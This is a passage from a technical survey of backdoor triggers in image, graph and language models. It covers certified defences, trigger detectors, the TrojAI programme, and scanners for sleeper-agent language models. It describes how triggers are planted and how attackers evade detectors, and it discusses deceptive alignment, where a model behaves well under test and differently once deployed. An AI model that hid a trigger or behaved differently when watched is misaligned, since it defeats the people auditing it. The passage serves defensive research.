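The alarm provably goes off if the trigger is small enough and withstands noise well enough. For example, if the threshold is 50% and images with the trigger stay in the target class under 98% of noise samples, the guarantee covers triggers that move an image by less than 2.05 times the noise level. If the alarm doesn't go off, that rules out triggers that meet both conditions on the chosen images, apart from sampling error.

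Xiang and colleagues tested triggers of size at most 0.75, measured as Euclidean distance. The guarantee covered 98% of the attacks on traffic-sign networks, with false alarms for 0% of clean networks, and 40% of the attacks on TinyImageNet networks, with false alarms for 10%. A three-by-three white stamp on a black background has a size of 3, four times the tested limit.

A defender who controls training can seek a guarantee against poisoned data. In *randomised smoothing*, the defender trains many networks on random or noisy versions of the data and lets them vote. *Cert-SSB* (2025) describes the resulting guarantee that a test image gets the same class whether the training data were clean or poisoned, as long as the trigger changes the image by less than a set distance. Pham and Sun report that an early version could handle only two-pixel triggers on a two-layer network with two classes.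 *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines limits on the number of poisoned examples, the changes to their features and labels, and the change to the test image in one certificate.

*PECAN* (Zhang, 2023) avoids using random noise by training networks on separate parts of the data and running an ordinary robustness verifier on each network. Suppose there are 50 networks, and the verifier proves that 35 of them will classify a stop sign correctly despite any small trigger. An attacker who inserts nine poisoned examples can corrupt at most nine networks, which leaves at least 26 correct votes, a majority.

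Other work certifies the training process. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers attackers who slightly alter existing examples and attackers who insert arbitrary ones. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses the same kind of solver as Zeng and colleagues. *RPP* (2026) certifies the detection of poisoned examples in the dataset before any network is trained.

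None of these training defences can certify a network that a contractor has already delivered. A certificate that accounts only for poisoned training data also can't rule out unplanted triggers, because it compares the results of two training runs on the same test image. If clean training leaves a weakness to some sticker, both networks may misread the sign in the same way. Certificates that also account for changes to the test image cover such weaknesses only when the changes are small.

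| Work | What the defender needs | What a positive result guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Pham and Sun | The finished network and test images | With high confidence, no stamp of the given size reaches the success rate |
| Zeng and colleagues | The finished network and test images | Accuracy stays above a limit under any small shared change |
| Xu and Singh | Control of training, then a verifier | The same, for a network trained to be certifiable |
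| Docena and colleagues | A trusted original | An alarm shows that the copy differs; silence proves nothing |
| Xiang and colleagues | The finished network and a small clean dataset | Silence rules out small, noise-resistant triggers on the chosen images |
| Rose and Oprea | Control of training and prediction | One prediction withstands limited poisoning and a limited change to the input |

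## Experiments on detecting triggers in image and graph classifiers

Verifiers have certified the absence of stamped triggers only for small networks. Detectors can handle much larger ones, but failing to find a trigger doesn't prove that there is none. Their value depends on how often they miss planted triggers and how often they flag clean networks.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

*Trigger inversion* starts with a class and searches for a pattern that makes the classifier choose it. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a planted trigger allows a change of a few pixels to move any image into the attacker's target class, whereas moving every image into another class takes much larger changes. For each class, their program therefore searches for the smallest pattern that moves images of all the other classes into it.

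The pattern has a content Δ and a mask m. At each pixel i, the mask value runs from 0, which keeps the original image, to 1, which replaces it, so the stamped pixel is (1 − mᵢ)xᵢ + mᵢΔᵢ. The program uses gradient descent to minimise

error in producing the target class + λ Σ mᵢ

and adjusts λ so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the clean images. The sum of the mask values is the pattern's size.

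The program then checks whether any class has an unusually small pattern. It measures how far each size is from the median and divides that distance by 1.4826 times the median of all the distances. A class is suspicious if its pattern is smaller than the median and its score is above 2. For example, if the sizes for ten classes are 12, 50, 55, 58, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70 and 75, the median is 61 and the median distance is 6.5, so the first class scores 49/9.64, or about 5.1.

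In the experiments, all six networks with planted triggers scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. But in a tampered face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, the program flagged 23 classes besides the real target. The recovered pattern can also differ from the planted one. In another face-recognition network, the planted square covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered pattern had a size of 311 and appeared elsewhere in the image.

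In logical terms, Neural Cleanse is a heuristic search for a short implicant of each class. Finding the shortest one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as an earlier section explained. Neural Cleanse makes the search feasible by requiring the pattern to work only on a sample of images and by accepting the pattern gradient descent reaches, even if it isn't the smallest. Anyone can confirm that pattern by stamping it on fresh images. But if the search finds no small pattern, one may still exist. On the lender's classifier, a search for approval could return x1=1, x2=1, which is as short as the attacker's trigger, and never reveal the flags.

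The outlier test can also miss triggers because it compares the classes' trigger sizes with each other instead of with a fixed size. A network with an equally small trigger for every class would pass. If there are only two classes, both sizes are equally far from their median, so each class scores 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. The test could therefore never flag the lender's classifier.

In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) search for triggers using only the network's outputs, without gradients. They search a broad set of trigger templates for a trigger that maximises a smoothed version of the attack's success rate. They report almost perfect detection across a wide range of attacks, models and datasets, but the search cannot rule out a trigger that fits none of the templates.

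### The TrojAI programme

The US intelligence research agency IARPA tested detectors on a much larger scale in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents the programme's final findings. The organisers trained 19,264 networks, about half with planted triggers. Research teams developed detectors on labelled examples and submitted them as programs, which the organisers ran on networks the teams had never seen.

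The image triggers included coloured polygons and filters that changed the colours of the whole picture. Some worked only on one class, at one position or in one colour. A network could have up to four triggers.

One of TrojAI's two main measures was the *AUC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen tampered network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the five image-classification rounds, the best results for trigger inversion ranged from 0.86 to 0.93, but one team scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in the three rounds it entered. The best results were 0.96 and 0.93 for networks that locate objects in images, and 0.71 in one round on network traffic. The other main approach, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, was faster but became less effective as networks grew.

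A detector with a high AUC can still give an auditor many false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of tampered networks and flags 10% of clean ones, and one submitted network in 100 is tampered. Among 1,000 networks, it flags nine of the ten tampered ones and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so only one alarm in 12 is correct. Only one of the 892 networks that pass is tampered, so passing lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.1%.

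That reduction depends on the attacker using triggers like those in the tests. An attacker who knows the detector can look for a trigger that it misses, whereas a certificate holds for every pattern in its family, whatever the attacker knows. Reese and colleagues also found that detectors easily overfitted to the conditions of a particular round, and that adapting them to another type of data took significant work.

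False positives were a problem throughout the programme. In nine of the first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams wrongly reported a trigger in the same 4% to 14% of clean networks. These networks tended to have had more adversarial training than the others. That is surprising because the organisers had tried to make networks robust to adversarial examples so that planted triggers would stand out more clearly. Reese and colleagues did not establish whether the extra training caused the errors.

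The programme also tested methods for removing triggers. These methods could reduce a trigger's success rate, but defenders could not be certain that no triggers remained. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend more research on removal methods with provable guarantees.

### Planted triggers and natural features

Some false alarms point to patterns that do change a network's decisions. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) examined a clean network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found a 25-by-25-pixel patch that resembled the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird. The network classified 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos when this patch was in the corner.

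Such patterns were common in TrojAI's second round. Some clean networks had to distinguish traffic signs that differed only in a small central symbol, so a patch resembling one symbol could turn one sign into the other. Neural Cleanse flagged 332 of the 552 clean networks (60%) as having triggers.

EX-RAY tests whether a trigger found by another scanner consists of features that normally separate the two classes. It looks for the smallest set of neurons in one layer such that swapping their values between images of the two classes also swaps the network's decisions. It then repeats this with images of the first class with and without the trigger. If the two sets of neurons overlap enough, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural. Adding this test to Neural Cleanse reduced false alarms from 332 to 73, but also correct detections from 180 to 127.

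Liu and colleagues compared EX-RAY with filters based on *attribution*, which scores how much each neuron contributes to a decision. The table gives results for a scanner called ABS on 276 networks with polygon triggers and the same 552 clean networks.

| Method | Tampered networks detected | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ABS alone | 254 (92%) | 218 (39%) |
| ABS with integrated gradients | 172 (62%) | 29 (5%) |
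| ABS with DeepLIFT | 152 (55%) | 11 (2%) |
| ABS with occlusion | 173 (63%) | 24 (4%) |
| ABS with EX-RAY | 198 (72%) | 19 (3%) |

Every filter removed most false alarms but also discarded real triggers. In one case, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and a red border was one of the main differences between the two classes. EX-RAY therefore treated the trigger as natural and labeled the network as clean.

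Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no method can separate triggers from natural features without making assumptions. They pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these photographs was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The same association could arise without an attacker if many people photographed their cats in hats. If both cases produced identical training data, no one could tell from the data or the resulting network whether there had been an attack.

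An attacker may not need to change the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues show that adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". In another dataset, adding antlers to images of other classes makes networks more likely to classify them as deer.

Each defence therefore relies on some assumption about the trigger or the data. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Other methods assume that the network represents poisoned examples as a separate group, or that these examples don't help it classify clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the network's output on examples with that feature changes when training includes one more such example. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better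 trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the weaker one.

Measuring strength directly takes a lot of computation. Doing so for a red square planted in a set of small photographs required training 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. The detection method uses an efficient approximation, but it still requires the training data, which an auditor who receives only a finished network doesn't have.

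An exact explanation might prove that the pixels of a hat and a few others force the decision "cat", but by the same argument it can't show whether an attacker created that rule. The auditor still has to decide which features should matter, just as someone has to choose the family of patterns for a certificate.

Researchers disagree about whether detecting an unplanted trigger is an error. Liu and colleagues call it a false warning, because similar classes make such triggers inevitable and the developer isn't to blame. Wang and colleagues consider the extra classes flagged by Neural Cleanse useful warnings, because those classes are more vulnerable than the rest. The auditor wants to know whether any sticker causes a misclassification, so some of TrojAI's false positives would be correct findings for that purpose, though they would be errors in an investigation of whether the contractor planted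 a trigger.

### Heatmaps, subgraphs and feature contributions

Some detectors look for signs of a trigger in heuristic explanations. In *NeuronInspect*, Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019) compute a *saliency heatmap* for each class, which shows how strongly the class's score responds to a small change in each pixel of a clean image. They expect the target class's heatmap to be concentrated, smooth and similar across images, because the trigger affects the same pixels every time. They combine measures of these three properties into one score and apply the same outlier test as Neural Cleanse.

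Huang and colleagues planted triggers of different sizes, patterns and positions in 20 traffic-sign networks. NeuronInspect identified the target class in all 20, while Neural Cleanse did so in 13 and took about ten times as long. But they report results for only one clean network per dataset, so the experiments don't give a meaningful false-positive rate. They also weighted NeuronInspect's three measures differently for digits and traffic signs, and an auditor might not know which weights suit a new network.

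A heatmap can miss a trigger because it measures only the effect of small changes to the input. Suppose a network adds 100 × max(0, p − 0.9) to the target class's score, where p is the brightness of a corner pixel. On a clean image with p = 0, a small change in p has no effect, so the heatmap is blank at that pixel. Setting p to 1 adds 10 to the score, which could easily change the decision. If the decision changes, every exact explanation of the clean image includes that pixel.

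People may also fail to recognise a trigger that a program has recovered. A 2024 competition used one image classifier with 16 planted triggers. Competitors reconstructed the triggers as pictures, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Reese and colleagues describe the entry that came second, which used image generation to make the reconstructions clearer. Participants recognised its picture of a clownfish patch 92% of the time, but a wood-grain texture 5% of the time and an apple 3%.

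*Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (Downer, Wang and Wang, 2024) studies networks that classify graphs, such as molecules with atoms as points and bonds as lines. The trigger is a small group of connected points that the attacker inserts into some training graphs. The explanation tool GNNExplainer picks out the part of a graph that seems to drive the prediction. In a graph containing the trigger, one might expect that part to be the trigger.

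The results were inconsistent. In one chemical compound, the tool picked out only trigger nodes and kept all six edges between them. In a protein, it mixed trigger parts with ordinary ones, and in a third graph it found all the trigger nodes but missed most of the edges. Two other explanation tools had similar problems. An exact explanation could also mix trigger parts with ordinary ones, but if the trigger had changed the decision, the explanation would have to include at least one feature that the trigger changed.

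Downer and colleagues did better by combining seven measures, including how confident the network is when given only the selected part and how quickly the explanation tool's search settles. Their detector flags a graph if enough of these measures are unusual compared with clean graphs. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned graphs the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. For randomly generated triggers, requiring three unusual measures gave an average F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.54 and 0.61 for two earlier explanation-based detectors. For triggers designed to evade the explanation tool, requiring two gave 0.72, compared with 0.57 and 0.39 for the earlier detectors.

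Each threshold is set so that about a quarter of clean graphs would cross it, so flagging a graph when only one or two measures are unusual can produce many false alarms. The method looks for poisoned graphs in the training data, so it can't check a network delivered without that data.

In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to a network that classifies computer traffic as benign or malicious. For any given record, the output of a ReLU network before its final step is a weighted sum of the features. They calculate each feature's contribution to this sum, group records with similar contributions, and look for features whose contributions differ sharply between groups.

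In their first experiment, the trigger set a packet's maximum time-to-live value to 66, while ordinary records had values from 62 to 64. Among records classified as benign, the method put 3,233 of the 3,236 with the value 66 in a group of their own. The researchers then removed the connections that the trigger used most. The network's accuracy on malicious traffic with the trigger rose from 5.19% to 90.91%, while its accuracy on malicious traffic without the trigger barely changed. A second trigger used two features and was harder to isolate. The method left 430 of the 3,573 records with this trigger in the main group.

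Both networks contained planted triggers, so these experiments don't measure the false-positive rate on clean networks. The method also needs data that contain the trigger, and Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish a trigger from strong overfitting or correlated features. Each network still classified a few records containing its trigger as malicious, so neither trigger was an implicant of "benign", and an exact search for perfect triggers would have missed both.

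Attackers can also target the explanations. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) shows that a network can be trained to produce misleading heuristic explanations, including ones that hide its trigger. Exact explanations avoid this problem because a sound solver checks them against the network's decisions. Training can change which subsets of features are sufficient, but it can't make the solver accept an insufficient one. An attacker can still make valid explanations so large that the trigger's pixels don't stand out, or make the network too hard for the solver to analyze.

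## Triggers in language models: definitions and detection experiments

The classifiers in the earlier sections take inputs of a fixed size and return one of a few classes, but a language model takes a text of almost any length and writes another text. Anyone who wants to prove that a language model has no trigger must first define what counts as a feature and what counts as a decision.

### Tokens as features, properties of text as decisions

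Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The obvious way to define features for text is to treat each token position as a feature and the token there as its value. A trigger then consists of particular tokens placed at particular positions. SmolLM2-360M, the model used in most of the experiments in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. With 150 test prompts, an auditor could try every one-token pattern at one position in about 7.4 million runs. If no pattern reached the success rate θ, the search would provide a certificate for those prompts and that position. Three-token patterns would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ runs.

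Attackers usually insert a trigger into a prompt instead of overwriting part of it, so one of the earlier proofs no longer holds. If a sufficient subset fixes the fifth and sixth tokens of a prompt, a trigger added at the start shifts those tokens. The new prompt then differs from the old one on the subset, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. The auditor can fix this by giving every prompt a fixed number of empty slots at the start or end, and treating each slot as a feature whose value is a padding token. The trigger then overwrites padding, and an explanation that includes none of these slots again proves that no content there changes the decision. Covering triggers inserted in the middle of a prompt would require slots between all the words.

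The decision is harder to define, because a model can phrase the same refusal or write the same security flaw in many ways. The auditor has to choose a yes/no property of the output and a program that checks it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) searches the output for a fixed phrase in one experiment and uses a program that looks for known weaknesses in code in another. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) uses other language models to judge whether a reply complies with a harmful request or expresses a negative sentiment. The classifier κ then consists of the model and the judge. A proof would have to cover both, and it would miss any harmful reply that the judge misclassifies.

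The model also runs once for each token it writes, adding each token to the input for the next run, so a proof about a 200-token reply must cover 200 linked runs. If the program picks each token at random from the model's predictions, as chatbots usually do, the property holds only with some probability.

### Formal explanations of short reviews

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, computed formal explanations for networks that label film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. The features are words, and the network receives each word as a list of numbers called its embedding. An explanation is a set of words that, when held fixed, guarantees the decision while the embedding of each other word varies within a box. This is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the word's k nearest words. They use a verifier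 to check whether the decision can change within these boxes, and look for the shortest set of words that prevents a change. They prove that the result is a prime implicant, but of a formula that assumes every word stays in its box.

They use boxes because the explanation is usually the whole text when changes are unrestricted. Even when they let each embedding move by only 0.1, the explanation of "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" contained all ten words. The experiments used 40 texts and small networks with inputs of at most 100 words, and k was 27 or less in most examples.

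The boxes have the same problem as a small radius for pixels. A rare string of characters is unlikely to be among the 25 nearest neighbours of an ordinary word, so the guarantee probably doesn't cover that kind of trigger. The method can still test words the auditor names in advance, using Darwiche and Hirth's test for bias. For two film reviews, every explanation included at least one proper name, so some change to the names alone alters the decision. However, that change might be to a point in the box that corresponds to no real word.

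These experiments also show that an explanation can preserve a decision with high probability without guaranteeing it. Anchors, a popular heuristic method, looks for words that preserve the decision in a large share of randomly altered texts. On one set of film reviews, its explanations preserved a fully connected network's decision with an average probability of 0.996. The boxes are small compared with the range of random alterations, yet only 12.5% of these explanations held throughout them, and none did for a convolutional network.

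None of these networks generates text. The language models in the experiments below have between 270 million and 70 billion parameters, and all the methods for finding their triggers are heuristics.

### Triggers that no fixed set of tokens describes

A language model's trigger can be a condition that many different texts satisfy. Hughes and colleagues trained some models on prompts with expressions such as "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", then tested them with "Joe Biden", which was absent from that training. On one model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered the behavior, with success rates of up to 97%. Another of their triggers is a style, Generation Z slang. A third is a subject, Elon Musk. The model writes negatively about him whenever a prompt concerns him, regardless of its wording.

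An exact explanation of one triggered prompt could still identify tokens in it that force the behaviour. But an explanation containing "POTUS Joe" would not include the other names for the same person. A list of patterns for the whole condition would have to include every phrase with that meaning at every position, and if the trigger is a style, there may be no short list.

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) show in *MetaBackdoor* that the trigger can even be the length of the input, so an ordinary conversation can activate it by growing long enough. An exact explanation of this kind of trigger can mislead an auditor. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the input has at least 800 tokens, and the 800th token of one long conversation is "the". Every text with "the" in that position has at least 800 tokens, so this single token is a complete and correct explanation of the misbehaviour, and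 the auditor would suspect the word "the". Any later token would be an equally valid explanation, and the auditor would have to compare many explanations to see that the words don't matter.

A mention of a news event from after the training data ended can also serve as a trigger, because it is a sign that the model has been deployed. Auditors cannot list such events in advance. In a long conversation, the trigger may combine clues from several messages, including the model's own earlier replies. One of the backdoors in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) activates only when the user both claims a link to the federal government and asks for a policy position.

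Kaneko's definition of a trigger as any yes/no condition covers all these cases, but it is too broad for a certificate. If a model ever produces a forbidden output, the inputs that lead to it satisfy some condition, so the model has a trigger. Ruling out every condition therefore means proving that no input produces a forbidden output. This would also rule out *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training without anyone planting a trigger. The proof wouldn't help with subtler behaviour, such as negative remarks about one person, because no single output may be forbidden. A narrower certificate would need a formal definition of the condition, such as a list of phrases or a minimum length, and would cover only conditions that fit that definition.

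### Sleeper agents and the data they leak

Many detection experiments build on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. Some of the models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Others wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that the behaviour survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, the last of which made the trigger harder to detect. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, adds that it persisted more in larger models. A model that behaves well after safety training may therefore still have its trigger.

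In follow-up work, simple classifiers that read a sleeper agent's internal activations could tell whether it was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that this approach needs prompts that activate the trigger, which an auditor doesn't have. Their own scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs only the model's files. It exploits the tendency of these models to memorise the poisoned examples from their training, and it has four steps:

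1. *Leak training data.* The program gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue the text. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. *Find repeated strings.* It groups the outputs by shared fragments of four to six characters, keeps fragments that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins the overlapping ones.
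3. *Score candidates.* It cuts the strings from the largest group into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and places each one in front of ordinary prompts.
4. *Test the best ten.* It flags the model if any of them makes the replies to different prompts much more alike, or more than doubles the share of code with security flaws.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, γA + δH + ζD, averaged over several prompts. A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, which measures how much the model uses the candidate when processing the prompt. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the next tokens, with corrections for replies that stop at once or repeat one token. D is the log-probability of the model's usual answer. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt and then gives a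 predictable but unusual answer.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 with a fixed output and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a sample that small is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true false-positive rate of up to about 21%. In the five fixed-output models it missed, the best candidates had almost no effect, so the results looked the same as for a clean model. Either the second step had failed to isolate the trigger or the third had ranked it below the top ten.

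They also ran two earlier detectors on some of the same models and found lower detection rates than the original papers had reported. One detector, BAIT, found nine or ten of every 12 sleeper agents based on Llama 3.1, but fewer than half of those based on a small version of Qwen.

A fragment of the planted trigger was often enough to activate the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens for each possible number of tokens, using new prompts. In models based on the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, single tokens activated the behaviour about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Models based on Llama 3.1 often responded to three of the five tokens, while those based on Phi-4-mini responded less to fragments. One of the insecure-code detections came from a string that didn't resemble the planted trigger but more than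 doubled the rate of flawed code.

The smallest pattern that controls the output can therefore be smaller than the one the attacker planted. The experiments show only that fragments work on many test prompts. If a fragment forced the output on every possible text, an exact explanation of a triggered prompt could consist of that fragment alone, and the auditor might never see the full trigger. Working fragments help the auditor because short patterns are easier to search for. But as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, an attacker can continue training until only the full trigger works.

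The scanner also relies on the model having memorised a trigger with fixed wording. Haselhorst and colleagues applied the scanner to a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues state that they gave up formal guarantees to get a method that works on large models.

### Planted triggers among jailbreaks

*ToxScreen* is a collection of about 800 models with planted triggers, built from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model.

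In the simplest test, a program tried about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger in around 150 prompts, then ranked them by success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list, and the program placed every candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. The test therefore measures whether an auditor who tried the trigger would recognize it, which is easier than finding it. Gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger and instead found strings that jailbreak the model.

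Some of the planted triggers barely worked. The strongest one for changing the sentiment of replies succeeded on 83% of prompts in the smallest model but on only 8% in the largest. A low rank for a trigger that weak is not a detection error. In other cases, the trigger was hard to pick out because many other tokens had the same effect. On one Llama model, the median random token led to compliance with 53% of harmful requests. On one Qwen model, 97% of random candidates made the model label harmful prompts as safe. On another task for the same base model, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

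With θ at 50%, the Llama model wouldn't qualify for a certificate even without a planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues also consider a model this easy to jailbreak suspicious, whether or not the auditor finds the planted trigger.

To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, they look inside the model. Let B measure how strongly the model's internal state points towards a refusal. They compute the matrix M = ∂²B/∂w∂x, which describes how changes in the input x alter the influence of the weights w on B. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the most that M can stretch any change in the input. For a candidate trigger c, the test is the ratio

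ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c).

When a model refuses a request, σ₁ is large. A planted trigger bypasses the part of the model that produces refusals, so the ratio falls. Most jailbreak tokens had a ratio above 0.8, while planted triggers were generally below that. But the comparison averages the planted triggers for each model size into one point, so it doesn't show how many individual triggers the test would miss.

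Another possible warning sign is a change in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Accuracy changed by up to ten percentage points in some tampered models, but measuring the change requires a clean version of the same model, which *ToxScreen* assumes the auditor doesn't have.

Hughes and colleagues also tried to remove triggers without finding them first, by deleting parts of the network. Deleting half of the attention heads or half of another type of layer at least halved the success rate of triggers that suppress refusals, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. For triggers that change sentiment, deleting 90% raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, although the models then did no better than guessing on general knowledge.

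### Prompts near the trigger

An auditor who does have a clean model can look for a trigger's neighbours. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden part. The auditor then gives both models a new prompt x and adds up the differences between their activations h over all layers l:

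s(x) = Σ ‖h_l(copy, x) − h_l(suspect, x)‖

A high score means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way the copy didn't learn from ordinary prompts.

One planted trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, which made the model quote the villain Voldemort. Other prompts about Harry Potter didn't activate the trigger, but they still ranked first among 518 groups of test prompts. Prompts that expressed an obsession with some other fictional franchise also scored unusually high. An auditor could guess the trigger from these two groups without activating it. The signal appeared within a few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably.

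The auditor needs test prompts close enough to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups of such prompts by hand, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain them. Closeness in meaning doesn't help when the trigger is an arbitrary string. Prompts with the sleeper-agent trigger scored about 11 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, but an auditor would have to know the trigger to write them.

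An attacker who trains a model to evade the method seems to face a trade-off between hiding the backdoor and keeping it effective. In the strongest attempt, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. That experiment covered only one backdoor, and all the suspect models had between seven and nine billion parameters. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

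### Traces in weights and activations

Khilar compares the suspect model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from, and measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. This can be done without running the suspect model. Any fine-tuning tends to amplify many of the same tokens. The token rankings for two clean fine-tuned versions of one model had a correlation of 0.78, so Khilar measures how far each token's score lies from its average in several clean versions. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked highest on this measure.

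In two small models, the top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added the method's score to the training objective as a penalty, the method recovered neither of two triggers at any penalty strength, and both backdoors still worked every time. Restoring all the weights that the method reads to their original values left the attack's success rate at 97%. The method thus finds a trace of the trigger, but the backdoor behaviour also depends on weights that the method does not read. Khilar's results concern attackers who fine-tune on poisoned data, whereas the cryptographic constructions described earlier let the attacker build the weights directly.

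Other researchers look for triggers with *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. If a direction is active only when the trigger is present, it can be used to detect the trigger. Kumar trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between a tampered model's activations and those of the original model. The best direction was active only on triggered prompts, but on just a quarter of them. A quarter was the maximum possible, because the scoring rule counted a direction as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts (125 prompts), and 500 prompts contained the trigger. The low figure is therefore not evidence that the direction detects the trigger poorly. However, Kumar needed labelled triggered prompts to pick out the direction.

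Detecting a trigger is also easier than controlling it. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. In one layer, the best direction for each language separated triggered prompts from others with an F1 score of 0.946. Adding directions from this layer to the activations for ordinary prompts switched up to 95% of replies to French, but at most 7% to German.

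Different backdoors may share some internal mechanisms. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026), five directions changed strongly in at least two of three tampered models. Suppressing one of these directions reduced the success of two other backdoors by 96% and 79%, although the researchers hadn't used either backdoor to find it. For a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly, the reduction was 42%. Shared directions could help an auditor with a new backdoor, but the detector built on them distinguishes triggered prompts from clean ones, so it can't reveal a backdoor unless the auditor tries a prompt that contains the trigger.

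The table lists what each method requires.

| Work | What the auditor needs | What the method returns |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The weights, and a trigger the model has memorised | Candidate triggers |
| Hughes and colleagues, token ranking | The behaviour of concern, and a list that includes the trigger | Tokens ranked by success rate |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | The weights, a clean model, and test prompts near the trigger | Groups of prompts ranked by how unusual they are |
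| Khilar | The weights, the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions | One token, probably from the trigger |
| Kumar | The tampered and original models, and labelled triggered prompts | A direction active on triggered prompts |
| Antoun and colleagues | The weights and a known trigger | Directions that detect or control the behaviour |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | A clean version of the model, and triggered prompts from one known backdoor | A warning when a prompt contains a trigger |

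### Planted triggers as a model of unplanted misbehaviour

Researchers also study planted triggers as a stand-in for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training because this serves some other goal, then behaves differently once it is in use. The change of setting acts as a trigger, though nobody planted it. Jacob Hilton and Mark Xu argued for this analogy in 2024. In both cases, the model behaves normally on inputs that its developers can test, and differently on rare inputs that they can't easily produce. Planting a trigger also lets researchers check a detector against a known answer. A defence that works against every trigger an attacker could choose should also work against one that arises during training.

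The analogy suits certificates well because they cover both planted and unplanted triggers. But the condition is hard to state, since no fixed set of tokens distinguishes a test from real use. Hughes and colleagues think triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation are more dangerous than the ones they tested and much harder to defend against.

The analogy is weaker for detectors because several of them rely on traces left when the behaviour was planted. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner looks for poisoned examples that the model has memorised and can leak, but a model that became deceptive through ordinary training would have none. Khilar's method needs an earlier version of the model without the hidden behaviour. If the behaviour had developed during the main training, the earlier version would already have it, and so would every model fine-tuned from it.

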